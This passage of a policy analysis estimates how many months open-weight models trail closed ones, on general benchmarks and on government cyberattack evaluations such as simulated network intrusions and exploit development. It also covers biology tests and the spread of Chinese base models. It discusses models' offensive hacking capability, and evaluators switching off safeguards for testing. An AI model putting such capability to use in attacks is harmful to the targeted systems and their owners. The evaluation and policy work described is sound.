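| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private): rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private): abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking exercises | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
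| FrontierScience: science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024: mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025: mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on the three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It was far behind only on the first three tests in the table, so those three account for most of its distance from the frontier. Two of them keep their questions private, but the third, the hacking test, is public, so private questions can't fully explain the gap. The mathematics scores may understate real differences between the models, because models that all score above 90% have little room to differ.

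The WeirdML team found a similar pattern with a different method. They chose 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and set thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, they measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. The team estimated from about 110 measurements that the best open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

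Some narrower tests give results in between. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind on cyberattack skills.

### Why the same model gets different gaps

The next table compares figures for individual models, which clears up some of the confusion. The Epoch AI column gives each model's lag behind the first closed model with at least the same score in the institute's September 2026 data. The Artificial Analysis figures come from yaroslavvb's tracker for the first two models and from Raschka for Kimi K3.

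| Open model | Developer's own comparison | Artificial Analysis | CAISI | Epoch AI's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 2 months | 2.2 months | 8 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | up to 2 months (coding only) | 3.4 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | – | 3.1 months | – | 4.7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail by an average of four months and CAISI estimates eight, but the two nearly agree on the two models they both scored. The headline figures differ partly because Epoch AI uses a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up, and partly because its figure is an average over five months while CAISI's is for a single model.

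Estimating the lag in months from a single model can be misleading because the closed frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. Kimi scored 151.0 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek 149.2, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Yet the first closed model at Kimi's level was five months old, and the first at DeepSeek's level was eight and a half months old. The closed frontier had barely risen between August and November 2025, so a difference of less than two points corresponded to three and a half months. The gap in points is therefore steadier than the gap in months.

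The indices from Artificial Analysis differ from the other two on how strong the models are. yaroslavvb's tracker matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a February 2026 model that scores about three points higher on Epoch AI's index. The choice of tests probably explains the difference. Models are likely to do better on tests their developers can see and prepare for, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

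Researchers with private test questions often have to run open models through companies that host them for customers, to keep the questions from leaking. These companies sometimes set the models up badly, and the WeirdML team warns that this could make open models look weaker than they are. Bad setup can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on its own cloud servers and first reproduced some of the developers' published scores. The WeirdML team also notes that OpenAI had access to some of the FrontierMath benchmark and that closed models may have seen some ARC questions, both of which would exaggerate the gap.

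However, all of these comparisons may understate the gap, because they leave out closed models that nobody has tested. Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best work for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. CAISI tested one restricted model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, alongside GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best generally available model until June.

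### Disputes over CAISI and the public leaderboards

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article contrasts the widening gap that CAISI reports between American and Chinese models with the roughly constant gap on the Intelligence Index. The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but the article doesn't identify a fault in CAISI's tests.

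Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, because the questions are secret and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description when it released the DeepSeek result. Changing two or three of the nine tests could considerably alter the eight-month estimate. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers may get less capability than the scores suggest.

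To limit bias, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and gave every model the same budget and tools. It also used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. The best support for its finding on DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Epoch AI, which isn't part of any government and also places the model next to GPT-5. However, the two organisations use some of the same tests, so their findings are not fully independent.

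Critics of public leaderboards argue that open developers look stronger there than they do in use. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier and guessed six. He expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and noted that its published scores came from runs at maximum effort. Moonshot's own comparison was more flattering. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 19 wins for Kimi K3 over GPT-5.6 Sol on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and 12 over Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten both models on a test of front-end coding, meaning the visible part of websites and apps, but a result on one skill is far too little to support that headline.

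Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says that American laboratories pay very high prices for new training environments, the simulated tasks that a model practises on, and that Chinese laboratories buy them later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese developers to keep up on any Intelligence Index test for which someone can build a similar environment. He thinks they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, but he calls it naive to say that they are close only because of overfitting, which means learning the tests instead of the underlying skills. He considers their models strong but less robust, for example in long working sessions. Closed models can have the same problem. Lambert says that Google's Gemini 3 had incredible benchmark scores but mattered little where people were using AI agents.

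Evidence from practical use is mixed too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work. The WeirdML team suspects that the gap is even larger on real tasks than on private tests, because closed laboratories learn from having more business customers, but it calls this speculation.

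The critics also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The WeirdML team found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. yaroslavvb's tracker shows it shrinking since a peak in December 2024. The trend depends heavily on the starting point, because DeepSeek V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart and R1 was much closer to the frontier.

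Comparisons between countries add to the confusion. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This is longer than its average for all open models, partly because America's Llama models were the best open ones for some of that time. When the WeirdML team counted only Chinese open models, the gap was notably larger before July 2024 and almost the same afterwards.

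### The gap that matters for a release lag

The lead in the earlier formula, *R* − *a*, is the forward-looking gap at the level of the developer's own model. To give an idea of its size, the table shows how long open models took to match five closed models that led Epoch AI's index when they came out.

| Closed model | Release | Score | First open model at that level | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
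| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.5 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.7 months |

These waits are longer than the usual headlines suggest, but they depend on small differences in score. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored two points below Gemini 3 Pro, and their error ranges overlap. Counting them as equal would shorten the wait to match Gemini 3 Pro from eight months to five.

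Raschka's figures at release are shorter partly because of how he measures them. A new open model can pass several older closed models at once, and he counts only from the release of the newest one whose level it has reached. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that is Claude Fable 5.1, which gives a lag of 64 days. But Kimi also beat Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's weights. If no other open model had passed Fable 5 in the meantime, a developer with a model of that strength could have postponed public access by nearly five months. Because the 64 days measure only the shortest of these lags, they are a low estimate for a typical closed model.

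A six-month release lag on the leading model would therefore have delayed public access to its general ability by two to six months, depending on the model and the index. Epoch AI's scores support the upper part of that range, and Artificial Analysis's support the lower part. CAISI's results are closer to Epoch AI's, but they show how old one Chinese model's level of ability already was, so they are less direct evidence of how long a particular closed model stayed ahead.

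Most Western developers that publish weights have less time than this, because their models are already behind the frontier at release. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, released on 5 August 2026, scored 155.2 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, had been available for download since late July, so by this measure Meta had no lead in general ability that a delay could protect.

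## How far open models trail on cyberattack and biology tests

A developer that delays a release for fear of misuse usually worries about one or two skills, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen. The delay should therefore be judged by the developer's lead in those skills, which can be longer or shorter than its lead on a general index. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months on cyberattack skills, compared with an average of four months for general ability. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in overall ability and only four months behind on cyber tests.

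Most public evidence on dangerous skills concerns cyberattacks, probably because it is easy to check whether a model got into the target system.

### Short tasks and a simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both candidates for the best open model at hacking when they came out.

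AISI first gave the models 70 short tests of specific skills, such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. It sorted these tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 for which it had results from older models.

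GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. AISI considered DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read the same results slightly less favourably, placing DeepSeek somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

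The other main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and ended about as far along as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

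AISI concluded from these results that open models were four to seven months behind. That range fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated network.

Clark thinks the longer gap on the network test fits a common suspicion that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The second weakness would be less reassuring, because developers are working hard to make models better at long tasks of every kind, and that improvement would make a model better at hacking without any training in hacking.

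AISI described the gap as narrowing because its internal tests had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But closed models were also improving faster by 2026. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. At the older rate, a gap of six to ten months meant that closed models could finish tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. At the newer rate, a gap of four to seven months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. By this rough calculation, the gap in task length did not narrow, even though the gap in months did.

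The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek. When an open model catches up with a closed one, attackers can therefore use the same skill many more times for the same money, though a lower price doesn't help them with steps the model can't do at all.

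### Kimi K3 and the most serious attacks

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), uses "The Last Ones" and a public test called ExploitBench.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. They give a model a known flaw and measure how serious an attack it can build, scoring its progress through 16 milestones. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The table combines the agencies' results with the exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

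| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | up to 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |

The figures for the US models on the first three lines are averages over several models that the agencies didn't name (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

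The ExploitBench score understates the difference that matters most to a potential victim. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress but never built an attack of the most serious kind, while the leading US models did so for about half of the flaws. On that day, developers whose models could build such attacks had a lead over every open model the agencies had tested, though nobody could tell how long it would last.

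The agencies didn't say how many months behind Kimi K3 was, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published two weeks earlier, allows an estimate. In that report, GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 hadn't reached that level by July, so it was probably at least three months behind on this test. The estimate is rough because scores differed between the reports, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21% in the earlier one and 24% in the joint one.

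How far Kimi K3 trails closed models on "The Last Ones" depends on whether we compare first completions or success rates. Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete the network, in April, and Kimi K3 did it about three months later. The agencies took this as evidence that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gave it initial access. But it succeeded in only one run out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. With so few runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

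An attacker may not need a reliable model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance that at least one worked. In a real company, though, the failed attempts might well alert someone. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps makes it look closer to finishing than it was, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed explains.

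The security company Irregular reported similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. On a harder set called FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is surprising because the model was only three to five months behind on general indices. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain this. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying its models through the public service would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few of hacking.

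If this explanation is right, delaying a release has an extra benefit, because rivals can't easily copy the skills that a developer's safeguards cover until the weights are published. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot's next model improved so quickly at hacking that the safeguards can't have held the company back for long.

### From GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Epoch AI makes a version of its capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity. In October 2026 the top open model on it was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of these scores depend on only a few tests.

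In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the institute's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry used the result to estimate a gap of six to seven months. They appear to have counted back from October, whereas AISI measures the time between the two models' releases. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights some weeks before October, so the model's lag at release was shorter than six to seven months and closer to AISI's estimate.

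Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later that month. Constantin reported that it solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. A version trained with the hacking data that Moonshot had cut solved 90.5%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7%. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may have had only 21 tasks. In that case, the version trained with the hacking data solved two more tasks than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's model solved one more.

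On 8 December, AISI published a more informative test comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. The networks have stronger security than "The Last Ones", and each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and AISI treats it as representative of the closed frontier that month. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Kimi the first open model to reach this level.

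*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. On the first network, a small company with basic protections such as antivirus software, Kimi completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the second, where the model starts outside the network without any passwords, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did, although it got as far as step 21. A successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Neither model completed the third network, Zero Energy, in twelve attempts. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be due to chance, so Kimi's slightly higher success rates don't show that it is better at hacking.

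Zero Energy is the only one of the three in which AISI did not plant a route for the attacker. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The best closed models had therefore moved well beyond Kimi K3.1 Pro within a month of the release of its weights. AISI thinks open models will probably reach this level during 2027.

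The table collects the comparisons that give a gap in months.

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
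| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber tests | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months, counted from October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4.5 months |

AISI measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of four and a half months up to the day Moonshot began selling access to the model. Moonshot released the weights twelve days later, so if a developer could have published a model with Mythos 5's hacking skills in June but waited six months, the delay would have kept that level of skill from the public for nearly five months. By Raschka's general index, the first closed model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level was only 64 days old when the weights came out. A developer relying on that index would have greatly underestimated the usefulness of a long delay.

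AISI and CAISI compared Chinese open models with the best American closed ones, so their results apply to a developer at the frontier. They don't show how well Meta's Muse Spark Open or Amazon's Ergo can hack. Both companies' models trail the frontier in general ability, so it would be surprising if either were better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only a direct test could rule it out.

### Reasons to doubt the measured gap

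The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They have no security staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI's two easier networks from December also contain planted weaknesses, and all three networks leave out cloud services, which many companies use. These simplifications make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company. They affect the gap between open and closed models less, because both kinds benefit, but the gap could change if one kind is better at avoiding detection.

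Other limitations probably make open models look weaker than they are. Testers can often improve a model's results by tailoring its instructions and tools. AISI says it made no special effort to do this in its July study, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly. Attackers who care about one target would have more reason to do this tailoring. They could also fine-tune an open model for hacking, whereas developers of closed models can prevent or at least monitor such fine-tuning.

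The limit on tokens is another possible source of error. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens. A model that reasons at length before each action reaches the limit after fewer actions, so Kimi K3 may have run out of tokens on some attempts when it could have got further. AISI doubled the limit for its December tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better relative to closed models than Kimi K3 had. But the model, the networks and the closed models in the comparison had all changed too, so the results don't show how much the higher limit helped.

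Hosting also limited the Kimi K3 assessment to a selection of UK AISI's and CAISI's tests, and CAISI based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, so it doesn't measure how well a model discovers new ones. AISI's December comparison covered attacks on networks but did not separately test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had its largest deficit in July. Moonshot's small in-house test is weak evidence that the new model has closed that gap.

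The agencies switched off the American models' outer safeguards, as in CAISI's GLM-5.2 evaluation. This is the right comparison for judging a release lag, because a developer that released the weights would be giving away the model's full ability.

A high test score doesn't translate directly into harm either. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos and that little had changed since its weights came out. Epoch AI's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, but in October Epoch AI reported that it had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) replied that such an attack is only one stage of a crime, because the criminal still has to get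 victims to visit a malicious website. After a wave of critical flaws came to light that month, he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and not a security expert.

### Biology

Far less is known about the gap in dangerous biological skills. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a biology test, but it measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but useless advice would score as badly as one that gave working instructions, so the results reflect a model's safeguards and can't show how capable it is.

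On the report's general science tests, which include some biology, GLM-5.2 scored within five points of GPT-5.5. Open models are therefore close to the frontier on difficult science questions with short answers.

Whether open models are as close to the frontier on dangerous biology as on hacking depends on what makes a model useful to someone trying to cause harm. If the main obstacle is knowledge, the gap may be shorter than in hacking. If a novice mainly needs help with a long project in which many things go wrong, open models may fall further behind, as GLM-5.2 did when AISI tested it on a simulated network instead of short tasks. CAISI's published science scores can't settle this because they don't test practical laboratory work.

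In a more direct comparison, the nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a single estimate for one open model, and it combines two very different skills. AISI's comparisons of open and closed models cover only cyber skills, and AISI warned in July that readers shouldn't draw conclusions from them about anything else.

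Biology is also harder to test. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a simulated network, but finding out whether its advice would help a novice in a laboratory takes expert graders or trials with people. Governments may also keep some results secret. Developers run their own biology tests, but comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does, doesn't show whether it is better than the open models of 2026.

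A developer that wants to justify a delay on biological grounds would first have to run the same biology tests on its own model and on the best open one, currently Kimi K3.1 Pro or a close rival. Without that comparison, it can't tell whether it is withholding a new skill or one that anybody can already download.

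## How open-model users moved to Chinese base models in 2025

A developer that delays releasing its weights can lose users, because people who want open weights may build on a rival's model instead of waiting. At the end of 2023, most open-model users built on French or American models. During 2025, they moved in large numbers to Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen family. Opponents of release lags can cite this shift as a warning, although delay can't fully explain it. Meta lost more ground than any other American developer while still publishing its weights on launch day.

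### Downloads by country

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT, using data from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By their count, total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. These totals go back to November 2023, so they understate how fast users were moving. Of the downloads added between March 2025 and March 2026, about 62% were of Chinese models and 32% of American ones.

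Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese total. It had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama, although the two families had been level six months earlier.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller Chinese lead in a wider analysis of 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators and text classifiers. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. Both shares are low because more than half of the downloads were of models from accounts not assigned to a country. Unaffiliated individuals received 33.8% of downloads, and international or online groups 23.8%. Many of these accounts republish other developers' models in compressed form. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads, more than any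 company. Downloads of a compressed Qwen model from such an account probably don't count towards China's 17.1%.

Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had received 41% of the past year's downloads. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the American share was 36.5%. These figures are close to those in the study by Longpre and colleagues if we leave out the downloads they couldn't assign to a country, which raises China's share to 40% and America's to 37%. Hugging Face probably treated such downloads similarly, since the two shares it reported leave less than a quarter for everyone else.

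*The ATOM Report* shows a higher Chinese share partly because it covers only language models, where Qwen and DeepSeek are strongest, and partly because it covers a later period.

### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files. Longpre and colleagues' study uses data in which Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, model and day. If a company's automated test fetches a small model every hour, *The ATOM Report* counts 24 downloads a day and the study counts one. Repeated downloads like these probably exaggerate Qwen's lead, which depends on small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models of six other organisations, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. In the study, DeepSeek led Qwen by 9.6% to 4.6%, though that may also reflect excitement over DeepSeek-R1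 in early 2025.

Automated downloads can continue long after people have lost interest in a model. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests still download an old model, OPT-125M. This is why their main analysis counts only downloads from a model's first year.

Downloads can also understate use. A company can download a model once and then serve millions of customers with it, and cloud providers keep their own copies. Hugging Face's figures leave out other platforms, such as China's ModelScope.

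The models that developers are most likely to delay for safety reasons hardly show up in these download counts. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads for which the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. A country's share of downloads is therefore weak evidence of who supplies the most capable open models.

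Popularity on the site is no better a guide. theCUBE Research notes that only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded in 2026 and the 25 most liked.

### Derivatives and traffic

Derivatives are better evidence of use, because someone has to modify the model to make one. Lambert and Brand count new derivatives with more than five downloads, excluding copies that only repackage a model for home computers. The share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The European share fell to 4% from a peak of 58%, which was due to France's Mistral.

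Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, so the figure may be unusually high, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025. Llama and Google's Gemma had about 10% each. These counts miss a lot of commercial use, since a company that adapts a model for its own product usually has no reason to publish the result.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures how much text the models process. Among open models, Chinese models' share of this text rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most-used open models each month, so smaller Western models may be missing. Longpre and colleagues also examined OpenRouter and found that its users and choice of models were limited, and that its figures over-represent models that are hard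 to access elsewhere.

The change came later in some places, such as South Korea. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) describes a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023. The American share fell from 79.5% in 2023 to 35.9% in 2026. Ma writes for *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the result, but the figures come from Korean newspapers.

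| What is counted | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 main language models | March 2025 – March 2026 | 62% | 32% |
| Downloads of new models of every kind | August 2024 – August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The same, without downloads that have no country | August 2024 – August 2025 | 40% | 37% |
| Hugging Face's own download count | February 2025 – February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
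| New derivatives of the main language models | February 2026 | 70% | – |
| Traffic to the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | – |
| Base models of new South Korean models | January – August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% |

### The figures up to autumn 2026

Developers kept building on Qwen through 2026. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. By August there were 151,448, according to Constellation Research, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Meta's had roughly 58,000. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the platform's autumn report, put the Qwen total at more than 170,000 at the end of November, roughly in line with that daily rate.

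Hugging Face's March count rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged with Qwen's name, and Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Fortune (2026) also reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months, alongside Hugging Face's figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Alibaba is probably counting more broadly, because Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, and six months at that rate would total less than a billion.

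Chinese companies made the six most-used models on OpenRouter in July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh, 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. 龙 also reported that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, which hosts websites and apps.

According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models. Some were fine-tuned, but others were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original model of that size.

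Less is known about how many businesses depend on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy but said much of that use was hard to track. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure is hard to believe for start-ups in general if open models from all countries handle only a third of requests on a platform like Vercel.

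### The argument that delay cedes the ecosystem

Developers can only choose from the model weights available when they start. They then fine-tune the model, test it and write software around it. People who make tools for running and compressing models focus on the most popular families, so those families become easier to use and attract more developers. If a Western company publishes a good model six months later, it has to persuade developers to redo work they have already finished.

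Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which Chinese companies improve each other's models without paying to train their own from scratch. A video-captioning model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made from one of Alibaba's Qwen models was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Luong thinks deployment in China's factories may add a second loop by producing industrial data that American companies would find hard to obtain.

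Lambert makes a similar case about Qwen's head start, and Williams, at the Washington think tank CSIS, makes one about cheap Chinese models in general. Hedlin (2026) warns in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open models a national priority. These writers mostly object that American companies publish too few strong open models, or none. A release lag is a milder form of the same problem, because the weights eventually come out.

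They fear three kinds of loss:

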